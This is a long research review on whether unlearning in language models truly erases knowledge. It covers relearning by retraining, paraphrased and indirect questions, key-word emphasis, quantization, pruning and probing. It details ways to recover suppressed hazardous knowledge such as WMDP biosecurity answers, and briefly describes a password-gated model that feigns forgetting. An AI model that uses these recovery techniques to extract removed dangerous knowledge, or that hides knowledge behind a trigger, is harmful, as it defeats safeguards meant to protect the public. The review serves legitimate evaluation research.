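Neither argument is conclusive, because the birthdays differ from the other facts both in being invented and in having been learned through fine-tuning. Mixing invented facts into pretraining, or fine-tuning a model on real facts it doesn't yet know, would separate these two differences. Roger stresses that the contrast comes from a single dataset, though it was consistent over several runs.

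If the contrast holds, it weakens a common kind of evidence for unlearning. TOFU, the benchmark on which Negative Preference Optimization did well, also fine-tunes a model on invented people and then tests whether a method can remove what the model learned about them. Success on TOFU may be a poor guide to whether a method can remove facts learned in pretraining, which are the ones developers usually want to remove.

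A later study, *Beyond Superficial Forgetting* (Guo, Wen and colleagues, 2025), repeated the experiment with the same split ratios on versions of Llama 3 and Zephyr, another openly released model, and found a much less clear contrast. The table gives accuracy in per cent on the forgotten facts, first after unlearning and then after retraining on T.

| Method | Birthdays, Llama | Years, Llama | Birthdays, Zephyr | Years, Zephyr |
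|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, before unlearning | 99.3 | 63.2 | 96.1 | 56.3 |
| Gradient ascent | 23.5, then 87.2 | 25.9, then 50.6 | no result | 25.3, then 56.3 |
| Gradient difference | 64.9, then 80.2 | 25.9, then 68.3 | 32.5, then 46.5 | 26.0, then 58.9 |
| Negative Preference Optimization | 71.3, then 78.3 | 26.5, then 67.7 | 47.1, then 55.4 | 24.1, then 56.3 |
| Guo and colleagues' method | 36.9, then 43.9 | 25.9, then 36.0 | 26.8, then 47.1 | 25.3, then 28.5 |

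Llama recovered the birthdays after retraining. Gradient ascent had reduced its accuracy to about chance, and retraining raised it to 87.2%, which contradicts the idea that fine-tuned facts are always easy to erase. Gradient difference is a poor test of recovery because the model still answered 64.9% of the birthday questions correctly before retraining. Guo and colleagues' results might differ because they used a different version of Llama, because the unlearning was weaker, or because of duplicate names, if they used the dataset that contains them.

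The results on Zephyr fit the original contrast better. After gradient difference, retraining raised accuracy on Years to slightly above its original level, but accuracy on birthdays only to 46.5%, about half its original level. That is still well above the 31.2% of Deeb and Roger's never-taught model, so some of the birthdays had probably survived unlearning.

### What the test can miss

Retraining on T works best when one change to the model hides all the facts. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that it might fail if unlearning hid each fact in a different part of the model, such as a different layer. Recovering one fact would then leave the others hidden.

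Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) tried something like this in *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*. They divide the forget set into groups A, B and C. In the first stage, the model unlearns A while still training on B and C, so it has to learn to suppress A separately. In the second, it unlearns A and B while keeping C, and in the third it unlearns all three. They think each stage adds its own "inhibitor", a mechanism that blocks certain answers. If so, retraining on C should remove the last inhibitor but leave the one that covers only A.

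They tested this on Zephyr with WMDP, using RMU for the unlearning. Retraining on C brought accuracy on A to 43% after ordinary RMU, but only to 26% after the layered version, about what guessing would give. By the usual reading of the T and V test, the layered method had removed A.

Then they retrained on plain text about the facts in C instead of multiple-choice questions, and accuracy on A rose to 36%. When they retrained on B, accuracy on A was 31% with multiple-choice questions and 44% with plain text. The unlearned model was the same in each comparison, so retraining on multiple-choice questions had failed to recover some information that plain text could. The order of unlearning also mattered. Retraining on A, which was unlearned first, raised accuracy on C to 50%, so the method mainly protected earlier groups from retraining on later ones. A tester who chose C as T and A as V would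 get a much better impression of the method than one who did the reverse.

Qian and colleagues also applied the layered procedure to SimNPO, a simplified version of Negative Preference Optimization. Accuracy on A after multiple-choice retraining on C fell from 52% to 42%, and plain-text retraining raised it to only 47%. The best attack may therefore depend on the unlearning method.

Roger describes a more deliberate way to defeat the test, in which a developer trains a model to act as though it has forgotten hazardous facts unless the prompt contains a secret password. If the model also resisted fine-tuning, retraining it on T would recover nothing, although anyone with the password could still get the facts. Roger thinks it is practically hopeless to make a model resist every kind of fine-tuning, and the test depends on that being true.

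### Why the test does not suit skills

The test has the opposite problem with skills, because accuracy on V may recover even if the model retained no hidden skill. Practice on some programming exercises also helps with others, so high accuracy on V would not show whether the model had recovered an old skill or relearned it. Deeb and Roger give this as the reason their evaluation does not cover capabilities.

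Roger is more hopeful about a related approach, which is to remove the facts that a skill depends on. For example, writing Python code requires knowing Python's syntax, so a developer could try to remove facts about the syntax and then test for them. This would help only with skills that depend on facts a model cannot easily work out again.

Dispositions raise the same problem, because training a model to flatter users on one set of questions will probably make it flatter them on others, whether or not an old habit survived. Sondej and Yang add that their unlearning method avoids changing features that many texts share, so it would need modification for tendencies such as deceptiveness, which depend on such features.

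### Do newer methods do better?

Several methods from 2025 and 2026 leave much less to recover. Guo and colleagues still use gradient difference, but apply it to part of the model at a time. They think ordinary unlearning changes a few "cover layers" that block the answer, while the fact remains in other layers. They first run gradient difference on the whole model, then use the size of the gradient on the forget set to choose blocks of layers that seem to hold the most forgotten knowledge. They put each chosen block back in the original model, freeze everything else, and unlearn again, so the block itself has to change because there are no cover layers around it.

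On Llama, this lowered accuracy after retraining from 68.3% to 36.0% on Years and from 62.4% to 38.8% on WMDP. The same kind of update can therefore leave far less recoverable knowledge when it acts on different weights. However, accuracy on Years after retraining ranged from 15.2% to 50.0%, depending on the number of blocks and the share selected. Even the lowest figure doesn't show perfect erasure, because a score well below the 25% expected from guessing may mean that the model is avoiding the right answers.

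Sondej and Yang blame the return of forgotten facts on side effects of unlearning. When a model unlearns that the capital of France is Paris, it can make "Paris" less likely by damaging what it knows about capitals in general. In a small Llama model, they estimated that unlearning the Paris fact also unlearned "The capital of Spain is Madrid" 84% as strongly. An attacker who retrains the model on other facts can repair this shared knowledge, which also restores the forgotten fact. *RepSelect* (2026) similarly attributes the reversal to overlap between the features that unlearning changes most and those the model uses for harmless text.

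In 50 runs, Sondej and Yang found that unlearning survived retraining if it happened before the loss on the retain set had risen by 0.1%. Retraining could usually reverse unlearning that happened later. They argue that Deeb and Roger recovered so much because they allowed 5% damage, though that limit applied to accuracy rather than loss, so the two figures are not directly comparable. A stricter limit would not have made gradient difference effective. When Sondej and Yang stopped it and another existing method at a 0.1% rise in loss on ordinary text, neither had lowered accuracy by more than about one point.

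Their own method removes the common features from each update before applying it, and changes the objective. Making the correct token less likely greatly reduced the model's ability to recall an answer, but not its ability to recognize it among four options. Disrupting the model's intermediate calculations reduced both, so they used that instead. They then unlearned all of their WMDP questions, retrained on 80% and tested on the remaining 20%. The new method reduced accuracy after retraining at least 30 times as much as the best older method, but that ratio exaggerates the difference because the older methods achieved almost no lasting reduction.

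A later rerun on Years shows the size of the improvement more clearly. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) start with a model that scores 68.4%. After unlearning and retraining, it scores 64.3% with plain RMU, 37.4% to 39.4% with Sondej and Yang's filtering, and 30.9% to 33.7% when they add their own Minor Component Unlearning. The best results are close to chance, but they come from methods that disrupt a model's internal representations, so they don't show that gradient ascent on the output can do as well.

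## Relearning from related or unrelated text

The T and V test needs a forget set that splits into independent facts. A novel or a body of expertise doesn't split that way, so many researchers use a looser test. They briefly train the unlearned model on other text, related or unrelated to the forgotten material, and check whether the old answers return. This gives weaker evidence, because the new text may itself help the model answer.

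### Reciting a novel after reading about its characters

In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) consider an attacker who can fine-tune the unlearned model, either because its weights are public or because a company offers fine-tuning as a service. The attacker has only text that doesn't answer the test questions, and has no access to the original model or the whole forget set.

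In their clearest example, they fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-chat on eight paragraphs of *Harry Potter and the Order of the Phoenix* until it had memorized them, then ran gradient ascent on the same paragraphs. Next they trained the unlearned model on over a thousand words of facts that GPT-4 had written about Harry, Ron and Hermione, such as their birthdays, wands and personalities. The facts included no text from the excerpt. To test the model, they gave it the first half of each of 15 chunks of 80 words from the excerpt and compared its continuations with the real ones using ROUGE-L, a score from 0 to 1 based on the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order.

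Gradient ascent had largely stopped the recitation. Training on the character facts then raised the score well above the unlearned model's, especially after gradient ascent and Negative Preference Optimization (NPO). In one example, the model finished a sentence about letters from Harry's friends word for word. To check whether the facts alone could have this effect, Hu and colleagues gave the same training to a Llama-2 model that had not memorized the excerpt. Its score barely changed, from 0.145 to 0.141, so the recited words must have come from what remained in the unlearned model.

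They found the same with book titles invented for TOFU, which a model can't have learned from anywhere else. They ran gradient ascent on questions about ten invented authors in Phi-1.5, a small language model, then retrained it on text that named one book by each author and asked for the others. For one author, the relearning text named only "Promise by the Seine", and the relearned model supplied the forgotten title, "Le Petit Sultan". After 30 relearning steps the success rate was 40%, while a Phi-1.5 fine-tuned only on the relearning text scored 0%. The rate fell to 20% at 60 steps. At 48 steps, the model answered the question about the same author with "Promise by the River Algiers", apparently adapted from the title in the relearning text. Titles were also harder to recover after longer unlearning, which could mean that ascent had erased some of them or that it had damaged the model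 more.

In another test, an unlearned model was trained on a Harry Potter book with every sentence containing "Hermione" or "Granger" removed, to see whether it would recover the name Hermione Granger. Before this relearning, the model answered a question about her with "Emily". After 400 steps it gave the right name, but after 1,600 it answered "Dolores Umbridge". The model had been unlearned by training on substitute words, not by gradient ascent.

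### From 1.27 to 6.2

Hu and colleagues chose 15 WMDP questions, found public articles on the same subjects, and had a language model write general background from the articles. A second prompt filtered out any text that contained an answer. The researchers gave the model 70 WMDP questions without the answer options, and GPT-4 graded each reply from 1 to 10. The average grade was 1.27 after gradient ascent and rose to 6.2 after training on the background text. Zephyr, one of the two models they used, scored 5.92 before unlearning.

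These grades reflect fluency as well as knowledge. Gradient ascent had left the model writing broken sentences, which a grader would mark down whatever the model knew, so part of the rise probably comes from repaired language. Multiple-choice accuracy depends less on fluency, because the tester can compare the probabilities of the four options. It also recovered after gradient ascent, but only with relevant text:

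| Text used for relearning | Multiple-choice accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 24.7% |
| Gibberish | 25.1% |
| Relevant background in German | 43.8% |
| Relevant background in English | 47.8% |

The gibberish result shows that further training alone was not enough to restore the forgotten knowledge. Hu and colleagues also checked models without the forgotten material, but only for the book titles, the novel excerpt and an artificial dataset of names. They did not run this check for WMDP, where the score rose from 1.27 to 6.2, so the filter was the main safeguard there against teaching the model the answers.

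Relearning can also improve one measure much more than the other. After unlearning with RMU, relearning raised multiple-choice accuracy from 30.9% to 48.1%, but it raised the average grade for written answers only from 1.89 to 2.24. Most of those answers were still a single repeated token.

### How one word can bring back the next

Hu and colleagues' explanation for recovery is that gradient ascent may leave the association between two tokens intact even when it makes both less likely. To test this, they had a Llama-2 model memorize lists of common first names in which "Anthony Mark" appeared repeatedly, then made it unlearn the lists. The relearning text was the same lists cut off at "Anthony", so the model never saw "Mark" again. During relearning, the loss on "Mark" fell along with the loss on "Anthony".

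The effect depended on how often the pair had appeared. With seven appearances, the model produced the pair in 8% of tests after 7 relearning steps and in all of them after 17. With one appearance, it never did. The type of relearning text also mattered. English text ending in "Anthony" brought the pair back in every test, and English women's names did so in 20%. Japanese text ending in "Anthony" did so in only 9%, the same as gibberish, so the word before "Mark" was not enough by itself.

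### One deletion request or a hundred

A company that honours deletion requests would have to unlearn repeatedly. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, study both single and repeated requests. They define two outcomes that developers want to avoid: forgetting is catastrophic if performance also falls sharply on the retain set, and reversible if brief retraining brings performance on the forget set almost back to its original level.

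For single requests, Xu and colleagues had Yi-6B, a model with six billion weights, unlearn scientific abstracts and computer code. At the highest of four learning rates, gradient ascent lowered accuracy from 78.9% to 58.2% on the forget set and from 65.5% to 49.5% on the retain set. The researchers then trained each unlearned model once on the whole forget set, which often restored its original performance. With gradient ascent plus a penalty for drifting from the original model on retained text, accuracy returned to about 77%. The 16-point retain-set drop under plain gradient ascent doesn't fit Xu and colleagues' classification of single unlearning as reversible and non-catastrophic, with a drop of only 2–5% on that set.

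Further tests covered up to 100 successive unlearning requests on Yi-6B and, with maths problems, on Qwen-2.5-7B. At moderate settings, gradient ascent ruined performance on both the forget set and the retain set, but retraining restored it. With about 100 requests and a high learning rate, accuracy fell close to zero and retraining did not restore it. NPO did only mild, reversible damage after six requests, even at the high rate.

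Xu and colleagues compared the original, unlearned and relearned models layer by layer, using four measures of what happens inside them:

- **PCA similarity** finds the direction along which a layer's activity varies most and measures how far that direction has turned.
- **PCA shift** measures how far the average activity has moved along that direction.
- **Centered kernel alignment** compares the patterns of activity in two models, with 1 for nearly identical patterns and 0 for unrelated ones.
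- **Fisher information** averages squared gradients to estimate how sensitive the model's predictions are to each weight.

These measures stayed close to their original values or returned to them when forgetting was reversible. When it was irreversible, they changed across many layers and retraining did not restore them. Xu and colleagues suggest that a small change near the output can ruin a model's answers while leaving its earlier layers intact, whereas changes in many layers compound. In their expansion, changing k layers adds 2ᵏ − 1 terms to the output, one for every combination of changed layers, so one changed layer adds one term and ten add 1,023.

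These measures describe the general state of a model and cannot show whether a particular fact has survived. A model that had never seen these abstracts would probably have much the same main direction of activity. The irreversible cases are poor examples of erasure because the model had lost its other abilities too. Xu and colleagues report one case of "seemingly irreversible" forgetting without that damage, but their retraining uses no more text than the forget set contains, so longer retraining might reverse it.

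Xu and colleagues found that retained or unrelated text could restore performance, but the forgotten text did so with the fewest examples. Recovery from unrelated text doesn't necessarily show that the model kept hidden knowledge, even though that text doesn't contain the forgotten material. Any working language model can predict ordinary abstracts and code fairly well, so repairing a broken model with almost any text should raise its accuracy on the forget set. In some runs, retraining on the forget set took accuracy above its original level. Xu and colleagues think unlearning may have strengthened useful features, but the extra training may instead have taught the model more about that text.

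### Recovered or taught again?

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) make this objection more generally in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, arguing that a test that retrains a model may teach it the knowledge the tester then claims to recover. They used Phi-1.5, which came out before TOFU existed and so could not have known TOFU's invented authors. They trained it on 100, 200 or 500 multiple-choice questions about these authors and tested it on other questions from the same set. Accuracy rose significantly, although the model had no hidden knowledge to recover. Feng and colleagues attribute the rise to accidental patterns in the questions. They say the training and test questions concern different people, but the set has ten questions per author, so this is true only if they split the set by author.

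One way to address the objection is to retrain the model on text too short or too unrelated to contain the answers. Feng and colleagues cite an experiment by Łucki and colleagues on a model that had unlearned hazardous biology with RMU. Training on five examples from the retain set raised its accuracy on a test of more than a thousand questions from 29.9% to 62.4%, close to the original 64.4%. Five examples could hardly teach that many answers. However, Phi-1.5 improved on questions whose answers it had supposedly not seen, so improvement after training on text without the answers doesn't prove that the knowledge survived unlearning.

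A better answer is to use a control model that never learned the material. If the same retraining helps the unlearned model but not the control, the difference must come from something left in the weights. Hu and colleagues' results for the book titles and the novel excerpt show this difference. Xu and colleagues compare only the original, unlearned and relearned models, and this comparison can't distinguish recovery from new learning in the same way.

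If the relearning text includes the forgotten material, even a model that was never trained on that material will eventually learn it, so the test has to compare how fast the models learn. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) retrains unlearned models alongside one trained only on TOFU's retain set, and finds that the unlearned models eventually recover the knowledge whichever unlearning method was used. The result also depends on the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. With plain gradient steps, none of the models learned the forgotten material, including the one trained only on the retain set. With Adafactor, all of them lost their general abilities.

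A model's failure to relearn knowledge from other text is weak evidence that the knowledge was erased. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) edited a model's weights to remove a secret, then trained the model for fifty steps on background text from the same field. The probability of the secret stayed below 0.3%, and below 1.6% in a randomly initialized control. Training on the secret itself brought it back within one to three steps, depending on which weights had been edited. The table of step counts has no never-trained model for comparison, but a simple classifier could still read the secret from the edited model's internal activity. Similarly, in *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), a few relevant examples restored knowledge forgotten through methods related to RMU, but irrelevant examples did not.

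### Shared topic or shared sentence structure?

Results like these suggest that recovery depends on topic. *BLUR* (2025), a benchmark for unlearning, sorts relearning texts by how closely their topic matches the forgotten material, and closer texts brought back more of it. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, argue that this ranking came largely from the amount of training. In BLUR, each text got one pass, so longer texts produced more updates. When they gave every text the same number of steps and took the best score along the way, related text lost most of its advantage. On questions about Harry Potter, paragraphs of "Lorem ipsum" filler worked about as well as passages about Harry.

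They propose that sentence structure matters more than topic. To test this, they started with a Llama-2 model that had learned all 200 TOFU authors and made it unlearn ten of them. The target questions gave details such as an author's date and place of birth and asked for the full name. The same-topic text asked other questions about the same ten authors, whereas the same-structure text asked for the names of authors in the retain set. They scored the similarity of two sentences s₁ and s₂ as

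1 − d / max(|s₁|, |s₂|)

where d is the smallest number of single-character changes that turns one into the other, and |s| is the length of a sentence. The same-structure text averaged 0.45 against the target questions and the same-topic text 0.23. Two measures based on grammar put them in the same order.

The table gives the share of target names that the models produced. The never-trained model had learned only the other 190 authors.

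| Relearning steps | Unlearned model, same-topic text | Unlearned model, same-structure text | Never-trained model, either text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| 23 | 0% | 80% | 0% |
| 35 | 0% | 70% | 0% |
| 47 | 0% | 70% | 0% |

With only ten authors to name, each name changes the score by about ten points, but the gap is much larger than that. Same-structure text also did better after each of the three unlearning methods tested, including gradient ascent and NPO. Models trained to answer "I don't know" forgot the names sooner, but recovered nearly all of them within a few steps.

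The zeros for same-topic text are surprising because that text contains the names. One of its questions asks where Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born and gives the answer, Kuwait City, while the target question asks for the name of an author born in Kuwait City. Neither model could use the fact in reverse. The same-structure text shared the target questions' wording and also trained the model on their task, answering a description with a name, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the wording from that of the task.

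Yoon, Hong and colleagues took a passage on enzymes from a biochemistry review and replaced its key words with nonsense such as "caravans" and "stalactites", keeping the sentence structure. After gradient ascent on the original material, about 24 steps of training on the nonsense version almost fully restored the model's answers to questions about the passage. Training on nonsense questions and answers in the test's format helped much less. Resembling the forgotten text therefore mattered more than resembling the test, although the nonsense version still named the main enzyme and so kept some of the topic.

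They also tested Harry Potter knowledge with ten trivia questions, such as "What is Harry Potter's birthday?" Relearning from character descriptions restored little, even though the descriptions at least partly answered five of the questions. Hu and colleagues had used essentially the same descriptions to revive the novel excerpt. Relearning from trivia about Frodo Baggins, Sherlock Holmes and other characters raised the scores strongly, sometimes above their level before unlearning. The same text can therefore revive memorized prose but not trivia answers, so testing with only one relearning text is a poor way to judge how much a model has forgotten.

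Yoon, Hong and colleagues attribute the effect to stock phrases in the answers. Many TOFU answers begin with wording like "The full name of the author is", so gradient ascent repeatedly lowers the probability of the same phrase, while each name gets far fewer updates. They found that the loss on stock phrases rose faster than the loss on names. When they supplied the opening of the answer, the unlearned model completed it with the right name about 90% of the time, without retraining. Most of the names were therefore still in the weights, and retraining on text with the same structure could bring them back by restoring the usual opening.

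This suggests that varying the wording before unlearning could help. GPT-4o paraphrased the questions in the forget set, and gradient ascent was then run on the new versions. After 50 unlearning steps, neither same-structure text nor supplying the opening of the answer recovered any names. The model also kept more of its other knowledge, with its average score on the retain set rising from 0.16 to 0.31. But the relearning text used the original style of question, which the paraphrases had been written to avoid, so another style might still recover the names.

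This finding suggests that earlier testers who chose relearning text by topic may have missed knowledge that text of the right form would have recovered. Feng and colleagues found that relearning usually took fewer examples when the examples matched the format of the unlearning data. A shared format may also help explain why the T and V test recovers so much, since T and V use the same question format. But it cannot fully explain recovery, because the birthdays in Deeb and Roger's experiment all had the same form, and after gradient difference, retraining on some of them still failed to bring back the rest.

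## Evidence found without retraining the model

Retraining always risks teaching the model what the tester hopes to recover. A tester can avoid this by rewording the question, rounding or deleting some of the weights, or reading the model's internal activity. None of these methods adds a forgotten fact to the weights. However, a prompt can still reveal the answer, and a classifier trained on the internal activity can pick up patterns the model itself doesn't use.

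### Indirect questions

Gradient ascent makes particular sentences less likely, so it may suppress a fact only when a question resembles those sentences. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark called SUITE to check for this. SUITE covers 25 facts about each of four topics: the Challenger disaster, the Salem witch trials, Steve Jobs's medical history and Britney Spears's legal guardianship.

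SUITE tests each fact with three types of question. For example, a direct question names the Challenger and asks how many seconds after liftoff it broke apart. The reverse question gives the answer, 73 seconds, and asks which shuttle it was. An indirect question asks how far into the flight the disaster of January 1986 happened, so the model must first identify the disaster. Each question has 15 variants, and a fact counts as forgotten only if none of them elicits it.

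Peleg and colleagues first trained a small Llama model to unlearn the Challenger facts using only direct questions. The table gives the percentage of facts the model still revealed.

| Method | Direct questions | Direct and indirect | Reverse | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 92 | 92 | 100 | 100 |
| Gradient difference | 0 | 12 | 8 | 16 |
| Negative Preference Optimization (NPO) | 16 | 28 | 92 | 96 |
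| RMU | 4 | 80 | 100 | 100 |

Tested with direct questions alone, the RMU model recalled one of the 25 facts it was meant to forget. Adding indirect questions raised this to 20. RMU's effect seems to be gated by the shuttle's name. It disrupted answers whenever "Challenger" appeared with a capital letter, even in a puzzle about the word's spelling, but not when the word was in lower case. The model also failed every test question about the shuttle's other history, such as the year of its first flight, which it should have retained. The original model had answered 44% of these questions.

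The reverse questions are weaker evidence because a model that remembers only that the Challenger broke apart soon after launch can name the shuttle without knowing that it took 73 seconds. Training had also included no reverse questions. When Peleg and colleagues added them, along with a more varied retain set, the share of facts revealed by any question fell to 4% for gradient difference and 12% for NPO, but stayed at 100% for RMU.

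A low score can also come from a broken model. Peleg and colleagues made two models, Llama and Ministral, unlearn all four subjects in turn. After gradient difference, Llama still revealed 38% of the facts and Ministral only 6%, but 84% of Llama's answers to the forget questions and 94% of Ministral's were gibberish. The lowest scores without gibberish, 3% for both models, came from JensUn++, which trains the model to refuse, and a model can refuse even if the fact is intact.

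Adversarial prompts that were not used in training raised the share of revealed facts by at most two percentage points. Retraining has usually recovered far more after gradient ascent or gradient difference, although those experiments used other facts and mostly other models. If a new wording that doesn't contain or imply a fact gets the model to reveal it, the model must still have contained that fact. Failure to reveal it under any wording tested is much weaker evidence that the fact was erased.

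SUITE has no control model that was never trained on the facts it tests, because those facts come from pretraining. A model also gets many chances to guess the answer, because each question has so many variants.

### Emphasizing key words

A more active way to change the question is to find out which of its words the model has stopped using. Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, measure how much each word in a prompt contributes to an answer by deleting it. (Strictly, they delete tokens, which can be parts of words.) Let LP(x, y) be the average log probability per token of answer y given prompt x. The contribution of word xᵢ is then

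C(xᵢ, y) = LP(x, y) − LP(x without xᵢ, y)

If the average is −0.2 with the word and −1.5 without it, the word contributes 1.3. The words with the largest positive contributions are the key words.

Zhang, Qian and colleagues compared the key words before and after unlearning, using six methods, three models, and questions about BBC news, the Harry Potter books and biosecurity. The key words stayed similar for 70% of the news questions that a model still answered correctly, but for only 35% of those it now got wrong. They conclude that unlearning works by breaking the link between key words and the answer. The biosecurity questions support this much less well. The figures there were 24% and 18%, so most correct answers did not depend on the old key words either.

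They then tried to restore the link. They took the questions that the original model had answered correctly but the unlearned model had not, and added a short instruction to focus on some of the original key words. In one case, emphasizing "How" and "Northern" brought back the right answer. The table gives the percentage of forgotten answers that returned, alongside the percentage from sampling several answers to the unchanged question.

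| Questions | Emphasis, after gradient difference | Emphasis, average of six methods | Repeated sampling, average of six methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBC news | 27.7 | 51.2 | 33.8 |
| Harry Potter | 42.9 | 30.7 | 15.3 |
| Biosecurity | 60.3 | 54.4 | 31.3 |

Repeated sampling can turn up an answer that has only become unlikely. When emphasis was used, the model always gave its most probable continuation, so a forgotten answer that reappeared had become the most probable one again. The added words came from the question, except for the short instruction and sometimes a question word, and the weights did not change. For the news and Harry Potter questions, this is good evidence that the model still had some of the knowledge.

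The percentages probably overstate how much knowledge was recovered. Zhang, Qian and colleagues tried several sets of key words for each question and counted a success if any of them worked. The biosecurity questions are multiple-choice, and a model guessing at random among four options has a 76% chance of being right at least once in five tries. They did not give the same series of prompts to a control model, which would have shown how much of the recovery was luck. Finding the right key words requires the original model, which an outside attacker may not have.

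The method cannot recover an answer if unlearning has damaged something other than the use of these words. Retraining can repair other kinds of damage, so it may recover answers that emphasizing the words cannot.

### How rounding can undo unlearning

Developers often compress a model before releasing it, so that it needs less memory. Quantization does this by storing each weight at lower precision. A common form rounds every weight w in a group to the nearest multiple of a step size Δ:

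Q(w) = Δ · Round(w/Δ), where Δ = max|w| / 2ᴺ⁻¹

Here N is the number of bits per weight, and max|w| is the size of the largest weight in the group.

Suppose the largest weight is 0.8. With four bits, Δ is 0.8/8 = 0.1. If unlearning lowers another weight from 0.32 to 0.31, both values round to 0.3, and the change disappears. With eight bits, Δ is 0.00625, and the two values round to about 0.319 and 0.313, so most of the change remains.

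Rounding doesn't cancel every change. If unlearning moves a weight from 0.352 to 0.348, four-bit rounding turns those values into 0.4 and 0.3, making the difference 25 times as large. But when changes are small compared with Δ, few weights lie close enough to a rounding boundary to cross it, so the compressed unlearned model shares most of its weights with the compressed original.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, tested whether quantizing an unlearned model brings forgotten knowledge back. They used gradient ascent and NPO, each alone and with one of two ways of protecting other abilities, either ordinary training on the retain set or a penalty for drifting from the original model's predictions on that set. The forget sets were BBC news articles and the Harry Potter novels.

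At full precision, the models with one of these protections kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they were meant to lose, but after four-bit quantization they had 83%. Gradient ascent with the drift penalty had cut knowledge of the Harry Potter books to 13% of its original level, and quantization raised it to about 89%. Quantization rounds the model's weights without using any information about the books, so it can't have taught the model about them.

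Zhang, Wang and colleagues think unlearning survives rounding poorly because developers take small steps to avoid damaging the model. Three popular benchmarks use peak learning rates of 0.00001 or less, whereas the 8-billion-weight Llama 3 was trained at up to 0.0003. Training on the retain set also discourages large changes. Larger steps help unlearning survive rounding but can do more damage elsewhere, so the team raised the learning rate and updated only the parts of the model most closely tied to the forget set. This helped, but the outcome depended heavily on the settings.

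### Compression with a never-trained comparison

A small replication posted on an online forum adds a comparison with a model that never learned the forgotten material. It used TOFU's invented authors and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The average probability of the correct answer on the forget set was 0.992 for a model trained on all the authors and 0.104 for one trained only on the retained authors. The replication also tested pruning, which sets the smallest weights to zero.

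| Method | Unlearned | 8-bit | 4-bit | 10% pruned | 20% pruned | 30% pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.028 | 0.033 | 0.672 | 0.187 | 0.979 | 0.938 |
| SimNPO | 0.088 | 0.096 | 0.210 | 0.112 | 0.333 | 0.935 |
| RMU | 0.067 | 0.083 | 0.649 | 0.124 | 0.963 | 0.940 |

All three unlearned models start below 0.104, so unlearning had made the correct answers less likely than they are for a model that never learned them. Rounding to eight bits barely changes the results. With four bits, the gradient difference model regains 64% of the gap between the never-trained model and the fully trained one, the RMU model regains 61%, and the SimNPO model regains only 12%.

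Pruning 30% of the weights raises the SimNPO model's score to 0.935, which suggests that SimNPO had not erased most of the facts. SimNPO changed the weights about twice as much as gradient difference did, which probably helped its changes survive rounding. Resistance to one kind of compression can therefore depend much more on the size of the weight changes than on whether the knowledge is gone.

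Pruning works so well on gradient difference because it removes the smallest weights first, and those include many of the weights that gradient difference changed most. In one group of weights, 76% of the most-changed weights were among the smallest tenth. Pruning a fifth of the model's weights also raised its general ability from 0.465 to 0.637, close to the never-trained model's 0.648. A developer who measured only general ability would see an improvement and miss that the knowledge had returned.

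These figures need some caution because the experiment was a beginner's project without peer review, and its description gives TOFU 450 authors instead of 200. The never-trained model also has a score only at full precision. Still, a compressed model is very unlikely to assign a probability of 0.67 to the correct details of invented lives unless those details were already in its weights before compression.

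This conflicts with Deeb and Roger's suggestion that facts learned through fine-tuning, such as their invented birthdays, are easy to erase. The model here had also learned about TOFU's fictional authors through fine-tuning, yet most of the suppressed probability returned. The unlearning may have been weaker here, since the models, datasets and settings all differed. Compressing Deeb and Roger's unlearned models in the same way would help settle this.

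If compressing a model recovers no knowledge, that is weak evidence of erasure, because weight changes can be large enough to survive rounding and still only block an answer. SimNPO resisted four-bit rounding here, but Qian and colleagues could still recover WMDP knowledge by retraining a model unlearned with it.

### Reading the answer from internal activity

A fact may affect what happens inside a model without reaching its output. As a model processes a text, each layer computes a list of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on these numbers. To decide whether a statement is true, it calculates

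w · h + b

where h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. It classifies the statement as true if the result is positive. The tester fits w and b to some statements and tests the probe on others, without changing the model.

The split is essential because a probe can usually fit any labels, even random ones, when there are fewer statements than numbers in the layer's output. A layer of the 8-billion-weight Llama model outputs 4,096 numbers per token. The tester should also train a probe on a model that never learned the facts. If that probe does equally well, the wording of the statements probably reveals the answers. If only the probe on the model that underwent unlearning succeeds, information about the facts remains in that model, whether or not the model still uses it to answer.

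A failed probe doesn't prove that knowledge was erased. For example, a model could encode whether a statement is true in two activations, each either 0 or 1, that differ exactly when the statement is true. The true cases are then (0, 1) and (1, 0), and the false ones are (0, 0) and (1, 1). No straight line separates the two groups, so every linear probe gets at least one case wrong. But the two activations still determine the answer, and a more flexible classifier would find it. A probe could also fail because the information is in another layer or at a different word, or because the tester used too few examples.

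A more basic limitation is that activations depend on the prompt as well as the weights. If unlearning stops the model from retrieving a fact when it reads a certain question, the answer may be absent from every activation that question produces. No classifier could then find the answer in those activations, though a different prompt or some retraining might still recover it.

Probes can also find what retraining misses, as a simple classifier did with the secret in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*.

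### Dominant and minor components

Xiao and colleagues examined which parts of a model's activity change during unlearning and which change back during retraining. Their analysis therefore explains the relearning results more than it independently tests them.

Researchers recorded the outputs of the feed-forward block in each layer of a 32-layer Llama model for every token in the forget set. They then used principal component analysis to find new axes for these outputs. The first axis is the direction along which the outputs vary most, and each later axis is the direction with the most remaining variation at right angles to those before it. The first few directions, called the dominant components, account for the great majority of the variation, and thousands of minor components account for the rest.

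Let h₀ be the activity before unlearning, hᵤ the activity after it, and hᵣ the activity after retraining. For a component v, the share of the change that retraining reversed is

(hᵤ − hᵣ) · v / (hᵤ − h₀) · v

If the value along v starts at 10, drops to 2 during unlearning and rises to 9 during retraining, the share of the drop recovered is 7/8, or 87.5%.

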